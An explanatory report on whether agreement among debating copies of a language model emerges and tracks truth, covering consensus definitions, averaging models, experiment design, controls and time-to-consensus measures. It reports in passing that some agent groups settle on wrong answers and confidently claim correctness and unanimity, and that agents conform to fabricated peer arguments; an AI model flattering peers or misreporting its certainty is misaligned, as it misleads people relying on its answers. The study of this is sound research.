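# Consensus among conversing language-model agents: whether agreement emerges and whether it tracks truth

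## What does it mean for language-model agents to reach a consensus?

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes answers to questions. Developers can ask several copies of one model the same question, show each copy what the others wrote, and ask them all to answer again. The copies often end up giving the same answer. Engineers use such groups to try to get better answers, and some social scientists use them as stand-ins for groups of people. Both have reason to ask how the copies come to agree and whether the shared answer is right.

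*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example of consensus. Three copies of a model received a puzzle about a cube with a positive integer on each face. Each corner is labeled with the product of the three faces that meet there, and the eight products add up to 1001. The task is to find the sum of the six face numbers. Working separately, the copies gave the answers 18, 1001 and 31. Each copy then received the other two answers, with the reasons for them, and answered again. This time all three gave 31. That is correct because the sum of the corner products equals the product of three sums, one for each pair of opposite faces. Since 1001 = 7 × 11 × 13, those three sums must be 7, 11 and 13, which add up to 31.

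In this report, an *agent* is one running copy of a language model with its own prompt (the text it receives) and its own answer. A *turn* is one message by one agent. A *round* is a step in which every agent reads the others' latest messages and answers again, so a round of three agents has three turns. In *round 0*, each agent answers before reading any of the others' messages. Papers number rounds differently, and Du and colleagues call this step round 1.

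The cube puzzle was a *contested question*, one on which the round-0 answers are not unanimous. Copies of one model share their training and often agree before the discussion starts. Counting those cases as successes credits the discussion with agreement that already existed. If two of the three copies had started with the same answer, that answer would have been the *initial majority*.

### What counts as agreement

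Agents reach *consensus* when their answers agree by a rule that the experimenters fix in advance. On a multiple-choice question, the obvious rule is unanimity, where every agent names the same option. With free text, someone must also decide whether an abbreviation and a full name are the same answer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses another language model to decide, instructing it to accept aliases, abbreviations and spelling variants, and to reject answers that differ in a date or number or that overlap only in part. The measured rate of consensus then depends on the judging model's mistakes as well as on the agents' answers.

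Other rules require less than unanimity. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compares three levels of agreement: more than 50 percent of the agents, more than 66 percent, and all of them. Among five agents, these levels require three, four and five matching answers, but among three agents the two lower levels coincide, since two out of three is just over 66 percent. *L-MAD* (2026), which concerns legal reasoning, uses the same levels and adds a hybrid. The agents first try for unanimity, but a supermajority is enough if they reach the turn limit, so a "consensus" under the hybrid rule may include a dissenter.

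When opinions are numbers, experimenters usually judge consensus by how far apart the numbers are. The numbers may be *credences*, the probabilities from 0 to 1 that agents state for a claim, or scores assigned to the agents' messages. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) used scores in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*. They had 20 agents discuss topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds, while a separate model rated each message on a scale from "against" to "for", which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Across 50 Bitcoin discussions, the average standard deviation fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1. A standard deviation of 0.4 is roughly what you would get if a third of the agents were at each end of the scale and a third in the middle. Yazici and colleagues reasonably treat the final figure as consensus, but the agents did not hold identical positions,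 and the same result would not count as consensus under a stricter cut-off.

The size of the largest camp and the spread of opinions can rank two groups' agreement in opposite orders. In *Opinion dynamics*, a review of mathematical work on how opinions change, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compare two hypothetical populations. In the first, 85 percent hold opinion −1 and 15 percent hold +1. In the second, 80 percent are neutral at 0 and 10 percent sit at each extreme. The first has the larger majority, but its opinions are also more spread out, with a standard deviation of about 0.71 against 0.45 for the second.

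The loosest measure of consensus is how similar the agents' statements are. Researchers use a text encoder, which turns a passage into a list of numbers, to calculate how close two passages are in meaning. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) reports 362 debates between agents running a small Llama model, with a mean similarity of 0.880 between final positions after three rounds. Such a score suits questions that have no short answer, but it can mislead because two statements may share nearly all their words and differ by a "not". *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) separately records whether two agents give the same answer, how similar their conclusions are, and how similar their reasoning is. Two agents can pick the same option for incompatible reasons, which comparing only their answers would miss.

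### Agreement, correctness and evidence

Comparing agents' answers shows whether they agree, but checking whether they are correct requires an answer key. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement and correctness separately. Its consensus rate is the share of contested questions on which the agents become unanimous, and its consensus correctness rate is the share of those unanimous answers that are right. Suppose a group initially disagrees on 40 questions, becomes unanimous on 30 of them, and is right on 18 of those 30. Its consensus rate is 75 percent and its consensus correctness rate is 60 percent. The other 12 unanimous answers are cases of *wrong unanimity*, in which all agents give the same incorrect answer.

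The rate at which agents reach consensus and the rate at which that consensus is correct can move in opposite directions. Shen and colleagues added sentences to the agents' prompts about how the agents regarded, trusted or responded to one another. On exam questions with known answers, some of the friendlier prompts produced consensus more often, but that consensus was correct less often.

An observer without an answer key needs to know how much a group's agreement should raise confidence in its answer. Knowing how often the group agrees, or how often it is right, is not enough to determine this. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) found that groups running a model in its reasoning mode agreed in 96.0 percent of cases on a well-known logic puzzle and in 98.7 percent on a disguised version. The share of groups that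 agreed on the correct answer fell from 84.0 to 24.7 percent, so a unanimous answer was right about seven times in eight on the familiar puzzle and one time in four on the disguised one. *Physics of Agents* (2026) reported more favorable results for discussion, with the majority opinion in communities of agents tending to move toward the correct answer on questions that had one.

### The debating agents of 2023

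Du and colleagues, then at MIT and Google Brain, wanted accurate answers and used consensus to get a single answer from several agents. In their "debate", each agent first answered alone, then received the others' responses and updated its answer over repeated rounds. There were no assigned sides and no judge. The agents ran on a version of GPT-3.5, which later models have long surpassed, so their reported percentages are of historical interest.

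In tests by Du and colleagues, three agents debating for two rounds answered 81.8 percent of arithmetic problems correctly, compared with 67.0 percent for a single agent and 69.0 percent for a majority vote among agents that did not talk. On school mathematics, the figures were 85.0, 77.0 and 81.0 percent, respectively. Each test had only a hundred problems. Debate's lead over voting is large in arithmetic, but in school mathematics it is about the size of the reported margins of error. The debating agents also wrote at least twice as many answers as the voting agents, so the comparison somewhat favors debate.

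Du and colleagues wrote that nothing in their procedure guarantees that agents will agree, but in practice the agents usually did. They described the agents as relatively "agreeable" and suggested, without testing it, that training on human feedback might be the cause.

They also found that they could lengthen a debate by changing a few words in the prompt. In one version, they asked each agent for an updated response "based off the opinion of other agents". In another, they told each agent to use those opinions "as additional advice", which made it less likely to give up its own solution. Agents given the second prompt took longer to converge and ended with better answers. Perhaps agents are more likely to catch a wrong answer when they don't adopt it immediately, though the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

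Some groups reached the right answer even though every agent began with a wrong one. Other groups settled on a wrong answer, and their agents then confidently said that it was correct and that everyone agreed.

### Agreement by averaging

Mathematicians had a theory of consensus long before language models existed. The standard version comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who in 1974 described people who repeatedly average one another's opinions. Each agent holds a number, say its credence in some claim. Agent i gives a weight wᵢⱼ to every agent j, itself included. The weights are never negative, and those that agent i hands out add up to 1. Its next opinion is the weighted mean of the current ones:

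xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

where t counts rounds.

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, start with credences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A is stubborn and puts weight 0.8 on its own credence and 0.1 on each of the others. B and C each put 0.6 on their own and 0.2 on each of the other two. After one round, A's credence is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.78. The left half of the table continues this calculation. The right half uses the same weights in a variant of the model that keeps pulling agents back toward their starting credences.

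| Round | DeGroot: A | B | C | Friedkin–Johnsen: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Limit | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

Under DeGroot's rule, the three agents' opinions converge to 0.6. This is higher than the mean of their starting opinions, 0.5, because A gives less weight to other agents' opinions than B and C do and so has more influence on the result. A has half of the total influence and B and C have a quarter each, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.6. The weights also determine how fast the opinions converge, and A's distance from 0.6 shrinks by 40 percent each round. The opinions approach one another but never become exactly equal, so an experimenter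 would still need to decide how small a spread counts as consensus.

The prediction of consensus holds whenever every agent influences every other, directly or through intermediaries, and at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion. The second condition rules out cases such as two agents that copy each other completely and so swap opinions for ever.

Real groups often go on disagreeing, and Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, offered a model that allows for it. In their account, whatever produced a person's first opinion keeps acting on that person throughout the discussion. A common way to write this is

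xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ) xᵢ(0)

where λᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how open agent i is to influence. At λᵢ = 1 for everyone, the model reduces to DeGroot's. At λᵢ = 0 an agent never moves. The table uses 0.5 for all three agents, and they come to rest at 0.81, 0.51 and 0.26: closer together than they began, but nowhere near agreement. More rounds would not help. Friedkin and Johnsen drew the moral that sociologists of conformity and sociologists of conflict did not need rival theories of influence, since one process could produce either outcome.

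Neither formula contains a term for whether the claim is true, so both treat a true claim and its false denial the same way. If A, B and C discussed the opposite claim, their starting credences would be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and DeGroot's rule would take them to 0.4, which is equivalent to a credence of 0.6 in the original claim.

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) proves that, in both averaging models, an agent's credence in an option always stays within the range of the group's starting credences in that option. The group can still come to favour an option that no agent favoured at first. For example, if one agent gives options P, Q and R credences of 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45, and another gives them 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45, R wins once they average. So a group that starts with only wrong answers and ends with the right one does not by itself refute the averaging models. Direct tests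 give stronger evidence against them. Yazici and colleagues found that their agents did tend to agree, but not where DeGroot's rule predicted. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) found that the language models that shifted at all stayed close to their latest opinion, as in DeGroot's model, and gave almost no weight to their first.

Theorists who want to study truth have to add it separately, usually through the starting opinions. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, sets each agent's first belief equal to the true value plus a random error. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Jackson and Golub, 2010) considers DeGroot's rule with independent errors that average out to zero. It shows that, as the group grows, its consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks toward zero. If one agent kept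 half the influence, as A does above, it would pass half of its error on to the consensus however many others joined. The paper also shows that speed and accuracy need not go together, since a society can settle as quickly on a value far from the truth as on one close to it.

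## How is an experiment on consensus and truth designed?

Agents may change an answer just because someone asks them twice, and a group may agree on the right answer because its members already knew it. To measure what discussion adds, an experimenter has to rule out such explanations through the choice of claims, starting opinions, discussion format, measurements, comparison runs and statistics.

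In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) documented these choices in unusual detail. They assembled MAD Bench, a set of 2,400 questions for multi-agent debate, and had three copies of a model discuss each question for three rounds. For 600 of the questions, they also ran the discussion for twelve rounds. They repeated the experiment with three small models with public weights, which let them inspect the probabilities behind each answer.

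### Choosing the claims

If every claim in an experiment is true, an agent that agrees with everything gets a perfect score. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) therefore used 15 true statements (such as "Octopuses have three hearts"), 15 popular myths (such as "Bats are blind") and 15 statements with no settled answer. Dhayalkar reasoned that if discussion raises agents' credence in the true statements and the myths equally, the agents are agreeing rather than weighing evidence. The unsettled statements show which way a group moves when it has no right answer to find.

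The lists are not well matched, though. Four of the 15 myths contain "only" or "never" and none of the true statements does, so the wording alone hints at which statements are false. The myths are also well known as myths, and the models' training data probably includes many debunkings of them. One of the "unsettled" statements is "A randomly selected adult in the United States owns a valid passport." This does have a correct credence, which is the share of American adults who own one.

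A simple remedy is to write each claim in a true and a false version, such as "Bats can see" and "Bats are blind". An agent with consistent opinions gives the two versions credences that add up to 1. If it gives them 0.8 and 0.4, the extra 0.2 suggests a tendency to say yes. Where pairs don't work, the experimenter can ask single agents each claim many times and select true and false claims that they get right equally often. The experiment then needs fresh round-0 answers, because otherwise claims that looked hard only by bad luck would seem to get easier during the discussion.

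The experimenter should also fix the answer key before any agent sees the claims, and should be clear about what the key measures. MAD Bench has a key for 1,700 of its questions, but only 600 of those ask for a fact or the solution to a problem. For the other 1,100, the "correct" response may be to refuse a harmful request, admit that a question has no answer, or share a particular moral judgment. Batra and colleagues used Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to write 610 of the 2,400 questions, and they report no independent human check of those labels. Accuracy across all 1,700 therefore only partly measures truth, and accuracy on the 600 factual questions should be reported separately. The remaining 700 questions have no key, so a changed answer can show that an agent was influenced but not that its answer improved.

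On multiple-choice questions, models tend to favor particular letters, so copies of one model may agree on "C" only because they share that bias. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, shuffled the order of the options to reduce this problem. Giving each agent a different order would reduce it more, but the agents would then have to refer to options by their text.

### Setting the starting opinions

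The most natural design has agents answer alone and then discuss, as in MAD Bench. This shows what a working group would do, but the experimenter cannot control how often the agents disagree. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 4,900 exam questions to groups of five agents. Copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, disagreed on 1,048 questions, copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 141, and copies of Llama-3-8B on 67. An experimenter who compares how these models behave on contested questions is therefore testing each model on a different set of questions.

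Experimenters can get more disagreement by raising the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Bertalanič and Fortuna used 0.4 because they expected copies of a model to answer too similarly at 0, while Batra and colleagues used 1.0. The GPT-4o agents ran at 0 and still disagreed on about a fifth of the questions.

Agents' own opinions also reflect their model's *prior*, the answer or leaning it has from training. If most agents begin with the right answer and the group settles on it, the cause could be the size of the majority, the quality of the arguments, or a prior that would have led every agent to that answer anyway. Assigning opinions to the agents helps separate these causes. Dhayalkar wrote a credence into the conversation as if the agent had already given it, then presented another participant's credence. Both numbers came from the same seven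 values between 0.05 and 0.95, and Dhayalkar tested all 49 combinations on every claim, so the results include, for instance, how an agent at 0.20 responds to a peer at 0.80 on both true and false claims.

A model may not hold the opinion that the experimenter assigns to it. In one experiment, Hao and colleagues told agents in the prompt that their previous answer had been correct, then showed them a wrong answer from an invented peer. But in 247 of the 500 cases, the agent had answered wrongly when alone, and in 193 of those it had given the same wrong answer as the peer. An agent that seemed to give in to the peer may therefore have returned to its own view. Experimenters who assign opinions should also record how the model answers without them.

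Randomizing the starting opinions keeps true claims from systematically starting with more support than false ones. If the draw doesn't depend on which claims are true, a group that ends up closer to the truth must have moved there because of the discussion or the model's prior. Random draws can also be replayed exactly. Dhayalkar generated the starting credences and the schedule of meetings for groups of 12 agents in advance, then ran the same scenarios through DeGroot's averaging rule, so any difference in the outcome had to come from how the agents updated.

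### Running the discussion

In MAD Bench, the three agents answer simultaneously, and each receives the question, its own last response and the last responses of the other two. Agents can also speak one after another, but then the first speaker influences everyone else, and the last speaks after hearing all the others. An experimenter who uses that format should collect all the round-0 answers privately beforehand and randomize the speaking order. Agents that see only the latest round also cannot notice that a peer has changed its answer three times. Giving them the full transcript makes this possible but requires a much longer prompt.

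The number of agents and the number of peers that each agent reads are separate choices. Bertalanič and Fortuna kept ten agents throughout and let each one read two, four or nine others, so the number of votes stayed the same. They listed the peers from most to least confident. An agent that follows the first peer on such a list might do so because of its confidence or because of its position, and a random order would separate the two. Dhayalkar's agents read one neighbor per round, and the groups of 12 formed complete, ring, star and small-world networks. (A small-world network consists mostly of local links with a few long-distance ones.)

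The round limit has to be high enough to answer the experiment's question. Three rounds may be enough to measure how agents first react to each other, but they provide little evidence of whether an agreement lasts.

Prompt wording can unintentionally push agents toward agreement. Hao and colleagues never mentioned a majority, consensus or the reliability of the other agents in their prompts. Bertalanič and Fortuna warned agents that their teammates "may be wrong". If agents are told to reach a consensus, their agreement partly measures how well they follow instructions, so an experimenter who needs that instruction should also run a version without it.

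The wording of the agents' messages also matters. Dhayalkar presented the same number in a short neutral message, a confident one, a hesitant one, and a long neutral one. The confident and hesitant messages were longer than the short neutral one, so without the long neutral message, an effect of length could be mistaken for an effect of confidence.

### Reading the answers

The simplest readout is a *forced choice* among fixed options, which a program can score without interpretation. MAD Bench agents finish each response with an answer in a set format. Batra and colleagues also used a more sensitive version. They supplied the opening of the answer line themselves and recorded the probability that the model gave to each option letter. If an agent had previously answered X and a peer answered Y, they calculated

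m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

which is positive when the model leans toward the peer's answer. Suppose a message lowers the probability of X from 0.7 to 0.5 and raises that of Y from 0.2 to 0.4. The agent still answers X, but m has risen from −1.25 to −0.22. This reveals influence that a count of changed answers would miss. However, an agent that has to answer before it reasons may choose differently from one that reasons first, so the two readouts need separate reporting. Fixed options also hide doubt unless one of them is "don't know".

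*Repeated sampling* means asking an agent the same question several times and recording how often it gives each answer. This guards against mistaking random variation for a change in the agent's position. Hao and colleagues sent GPT-4o three identical requests for each of 198 difficult science questions, and 22.4 percent of the pairs of answers to the same question differed. The drawback is that precise estimates take many samples. If an agent chooses an option 70 percent of the time, an estimate from five samples has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, and an estimate from a hundred samples still has one of almost 5.

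Open questions often require a *judge model* to score free text. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recorded agents' stances on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and had a judge model rate the reasoning in each message from 0 to 1. They measured engagement by multiplying each change of stance by the reasoning rating, so a two-step move rated 0.5 counts as much as a one-step move rated 1. They warn that judge models are sensitive to how the prompt is framed and to surface features of the text.

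Human checks can show how reliable automatic labels are. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, three people annotated each of 200 failed discussions. The automatic labels agreed well with the final human labels, scoring 0.91 for broad types of error and 0.84 for narrow ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also hid the outcome when a model labeled errors in successful discussions. This is a sensible precaution because a judge given the outcome may interpret the transcript differently.

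For credences, Dhayalkar avoided sampling altogether. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. Dhayalkar asked for a two-digit percentage from 00 to 99 and calculated the average of all the answers the model might give, weighted by their probabilities:

x = (1/99) Σ (10d₁ + d₂) · p(d₁) · p(d₂ | d₁)

The sum runs over every first digit d₁ and second digit d₂ from 0 to 9, and p(d₂ | d₁) is the probability of the second digit given the first. Suppose the model's first digit is 7 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4. After a 7, it is equally likely to write 0 or 5, and after an 8 it always writes 0. The average answer is 0.6 × 72.5 + 0.4 × 80 = 75.5, and dividing by 99 gives a credence of 0.76.

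This method gives almost the same result every time and never fails to parse, but it has its own pitfalls:

- An average can conceal a split. A model that is equally likely to write 05 and 95 gets a credence of about 0.5, as does a model that always writes 50.
- Dhayalkar rescaled the digit probabilities to add up to 1, which discards any probability of a refusal or some other reply. An experimenter should report how much probability this step removes.
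- Models divide numbers into tokens differently. Llama has a single token for each number from 00 to 99, so the calculation uses those 100 probabilities directly, while Mistral puts a space token before the digits.
- Dividing by 99 turns a written 95 into 0.96. Assigned opinions need the same conversion, or an agent that merely repeats its number will seem to have moved.
- Developers of closed models often don't release the full token probabilities, and experimenters then have to fall back on sampling or stated percentages.

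The timing of probability measurements also matters. Hao and colleagues recorded the probability of the final answer after the agent had written out its reasoning. By then, the agent has usually argued for one option, so a high probability does not show that it was confident before it began reasoning.

### Controls

Each comparison run removes a different explanation for the result.

| Comparison | What the agents receive | Explanation it removes |
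|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | Nothing after round 0 | Several answers are better than one, even without discussion |
| Reflection control | Their own last answers, for as many rounds as the discussion | Agents change when they answer again |
| No-message control | An assigned opinion and a request to answer again | Agents abandon assigned opinions by themselves |
| Irrelevant messages | Other agents' reasoning about different questions | Any additional text would have the same effect |
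| Fabricated messages | Answers or arguments that the experimenter supplies | The peers happened to give the answer the agent was about to reach |

Batra and colleagues call their plain vote "compute-matched", but it uses only the three answers from round 0, while three rounds of discussion bring the total to twelve. A vote among twelve separate answers would be a fairer comparison, although the discussing agents would still read far more text.

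The *reflection control* in MAD Bench uses the same round message as the discussion, with the other agents' responses removed. The rest of the wording should stay the same because it can affect how often agents change their answers. When Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o its previous answer, it changed 8.8 percent of its answers if asked to "answer this question again" and 16.7 percent if asked to "reconsider". In Dhayalkar's no-message control, the agent is told to "reconsider" its estimate, but the version with a peer's message doesn't include that instruction, so the control may overstate how much agents change their estimates without social influence.

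Hao and colleagues started three parallel runs from each round-0 answer. The agent saw only its own answer in the first, also saw the other agents' answers in the second, and saw their reasoning too in the third. They counted a change as *conformity*, a change made because others hold a different answer, only if the agent kept its answer when alone but adopted a peer's answer when it saw the others' answers. This is stricter than comparing answers before and after a discussion, but chance can still produce false cases. An agent that ignores its peers but changes its answer one time in five whenever it is asked again would keep its answer when alone and change it when shown theirs 16 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.2), and some of those changes would happen to match a peer's answer. Repeating each run several times would show how common this is.

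Irrelevant messages used as a control are hard to match to relevant ones in other respects. Bertalanič and Fortuna gave agents reasoning from unrelated problems, which could still contain a useful method or remind them of the answer format. The prompts also differed in length. On math problems, agents running Qwen2.5-7B used 13,410 tokens per problem with irrelevant messages and 18,240 with relevant ones. Batra and colleagues tested what an agent's own reasoning contributed to its answer by substituting two kinds of text. One was a neutral sentence repeated to match the reasoning's length, and the other was reasoning about a different question, which controlled for style.

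Fabricated messages give the experimenter the most control. Hao and colleagues had an invented peer give the same wrong answer in four forms: by itself, with a claim that it was correct, with general text that didn't address the question, and with a plausible but mistaken argument. Keeping the answer fixed isolates the effect of its presentation, though the forms also differed in length by up to about 230 tokens. The researchers chose cases in which agents seemed easy to mislead, so the results can be used to compare the four forms but not to estimate how often agents adopt wrong answers in ordinary discussions.

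### Analyzing the results

Answers to the same question resemble one another, particularly when they come from copies of one model, so treating each answer as an independent observation makes the results look too certain. Hao and colleagues analyzed 5,200 answers, five for each of 1,040 questions. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the 5,200 answers would contain about as much information as 5,200 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or roughly 1,730, independent ones.

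Batra and colleagues calculated the confidence interval with a *bootstrap* over questions. They randomly drew as many questions as were in the original set, allowing repeats, and kept all the answers to each question they drew. They then recalculated the result and repeated the procedure 2,000 times. The confidence interval was the middle 95 percent of these results.

Questions can also be near-copies of each other. The 700 MAD Bench questions without an answer key come from only 106 scenarios and 56 claims. Batra and colleagues recommend keeping variants of a scenario together when resampling, but they say they resampled individual questions for their own intervals, which may make some of them too narrow. Repeated runs of the same problem can also make intervals too narrow. Bertalanič and Fortuna report a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points for discussion on 1,017 math problems, which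 matches a calculation that treats three runs of each problem as 3,051 separate problems. Counting each problem once would give about 3 points.

Comparing two setups on the same questions is usually more informative than comparing their averages on different questions, because both setups then face the same hard questions. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* uses the same questions to compare setups that differ in a single feature, such as team size. It also corrects for the number of comparisons, because some features will appear to have an effect by chance if enough are tested.

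Reporting contested questions separately leaves a smaller sample. In the twelve-round part of MAD Bench, Batra and colleagues had only about 45 contested groups for estimating how often agents agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. Some questions are also contested only by chance, and the agents would agree more if they just answered again. A reflection control on the same questions shows how much of the later agreement comes from answering again.

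Unreadable answers can also bias the comparison. Batra and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their program could not read it. Most such failures occurred in round 0, which lowered the initial vote's score and made discussion look better by comparison. They therefore based their main comparison on questions where every agent gave a readable answer in round 0 and in the last round of both conditions. On those questions, discussion's apparent gain over voting shrank from about three percentage points to about one or less. Since this filter may remove harder questions, a careful report gives the number removed and the results with and without the filter.

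Many unreadable answers come from token limits that cut agents off before they finish. With a limit of 512 tokens, 28 to 50 percent of the responses from one MAD Bench model ended before the final answer, so Batra and colleagues allowed 2,048. With a limit of 350, 82.2 percent of Ministral-3-8B's answers to multiple-choice questions were invalid, so Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the limit to 1,024 for those questions. They kept 350 for math, where truncation may still have hurt that model's results.

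Experimenters can reduce the problem of failed model calls by repeating them with the same prompt and recording those that never succeed. Hao and colleagues lost eight of their 1,048 contested questions because the second-round records were missing.

### A protocol to run

The following experiment tests whether five agents agree more readily on true claims than on false ones.

1. Choose 100 facts and write a true and a false statement about each, similar in length and style. Add 50 unsettled statements. Record a source for every answer and freeze the list.
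2. Put each of the 250 statements to five copies of one model in separate conversations at temperature 1. Ask for "true" or "false" and a credence, and save these as the round-0 answers.
3. Continue from the same round-0 answers in three separate runs of five rounds each: a discussion, a reflection control and a run with irrelevant messages. Agents answer simultaneously and see the messages in random order. Use the same request to answer again in every run, and do not mention agreement.
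4. For the 200 statements with a key, collect 25 more separate answers each. Together with round 0, this allows a vote among 30 answers, as many as a discussion produces. The whole experiment takes 25,000 calls.
5. Before starting, try out the prompts on other statements and raise the token limit until fewer than 1 percent of responses are cut off. Repeat failed calls up to three times.
6. Define consensus as five matching answers. Treat a group with a missing answer as having no consensus, and report how many such groups there are.
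7. For true and false statements separately, report how often groups reach consensus and how often they are unanimously wrong. Compare the accuracy of the final majority with that of both votes. Give every figure for all statements and for contested ones.
8. Calculate confidence intervals from 2,000 bootstrap samples of the 100 facts, keeping both versions of a fact and all its answers together. Resample the unsettled statements separately.
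9. To separate the effect of discussion from the model's prior, repeat the discussion with randomly assigned starting answers, alongside a no-message control with the same assignments.

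## How is time to consensus measured?

*Time to consensus* is the number of rounds until the agents' answers meet the consensus rule. Because researchers use different rules, they can report different times for the same discussion. The table shows an invented discussion in which five agents state their credence in a claim. An agent with a credence above 0.5 counts as answering "true".

| Round | Credences | Agents answering "true" | Standard deviation |
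|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 | 3 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 | 4 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | 5 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 | 4 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 5 | 0.05 |

### First agreement and lasting agreement

If aᵢ(t) is the answer of agent i in round t, the first round of unanimity is

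T_first = min {t : a₁(t) = a₂(t) = … = aₙ(t)}

In the example this is round 2. But the fifth agent goes back to "false" in round 3, so a researcher interested in lasting agreement would look for the first round after which no agent changes its answer:

T_settled = min {t : aᵢ(u) = aᵢ(t) for every agent i and every round u > t}

The last round in which any agent changes its answer is round 4. Credences still move in round 5, but no answer changes. Batra and colleagues used this measure in their twelve-round discussions.

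A group can settle without agreeing, for example if its agents stay split four to one, so a report of T_settled should also give the share of settled groups that are unanimous. T_settled also depends on when the run ends. Every group counts as settled by the last round, because no rounds remain in which its agents could change their answers. A group that settles in round 11 of 12 has kept its answers for only one more round, which is weak evidence that it would keep them for ten.

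The choice between the two measures can change how models compare. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, had groups of ten agents play a *naming game*, in which agents meet in pairs and try to choose the same made-up word. They ran the game for 200 rounds with the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and compared 72 runs of each in which the agents remembered earlier meetings and the pairing rule did not keep unlike agents apart. All 72 groups of each model reached unanimity at some point. Every group of the smaller model later lost it, and none was unanimous throughout the last 20 rounds, whereas only three groups of the larger model ever lost it, and all 72 were unanimous throughout the last 20 rounds.

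First agreement is sometimes a good guide to lasting agreement. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) used debating agents to judge whether documents were relevant to search queries. In 651 cases where the agents agreed in round 1, the researchers continued the debates to round 5 and judged the agreement stable. The error rate of these agreements stayed between 3.9 and 5.1 percent.

An experimenter who ends each run at the first unanimous round cannot tell which of these patterns applies. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of medical questions, ends discussions this way, so final agreement is 100 percent for every question that converged. The researchers therefore looked earlier in the discussions, for instance by counting how often a new answer overtook the leading one.

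### Quorums and spreads

Waiting for every agent may be unnecessary. The time to a *quorum*, meaning a fixed number q of agents that must agree, is

T_quorum = min {t : at least q agents give the same answer in round t}

With q = 4, the example reaches its quorum in round 1. The answer that has a quorum can change in later rounds, so *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also requires the same answer to keep its quorum for β consecutive rounds. The paper's example has three agents, a quorum of two and β = 2. Two agents answer 17 in round 1, but two answer 13, which is correct, in rounds 2 and 3. The rule accepts 13 in round 3, whereas with β = 1 it would have accepted 17 in round 1.

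A rule of this kind gives two possible consensus times, the round in which agreement begins (here 2) and the round that confirms it (here 3). Papers should state which one they report, because the gap between the two grows with β.

For numerical opinions, researchers can time how long the spread takes to fall below a threshold ε. If s(t) is the standard deviation in round t,

T_ε = min {t : s(t) < ε}

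With a threshold of ε = 0.1, the example counts as agreement in round 2, stops counting in round 3 and counts again in round 4. If agreement requires two consecutive rounds below the threshold, it starts in round 4 instead of round 2.

In very large groups, the criterion for consensus must allow some disagreement, because a single agent using a different word would prevent unanimity. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated naming games with 1,000 to 100,000 agents and two possible words. They recorded consensus when more than 98 percent of recent meetings ended in a match. If agents meet at random, this happens when about 99 percent of them use the same word, since 0.99² + 0.01² ≈ 0.98.

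A threshold is useful only if it applies to a quantity that measures consensus. Hirota, Sathis Kanna and colleagues (2026), in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, gave 50 agents different estimates of the time of day at which an event would peak, and asked each to average its estimate with those of its neighbors on a ring. For each agent, they calculated how closely its neighborhood agreed. They recorded when the gap between the best- and worst-agreeing neighborhoods fell below 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, and stayed there for five consecutive rounds. A small gap shows that all neighborhoods agree about equally well, but the panel as a whole may not agree at all. Of the 90 runs whose average gap was below 0.03, 36 had estimates spread around the whole clock, with each agent close to its neighbors and far from the agents across the ring. Hirota and colleagues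 rightly conclude that researchers should also measure agreement across the whole panel.

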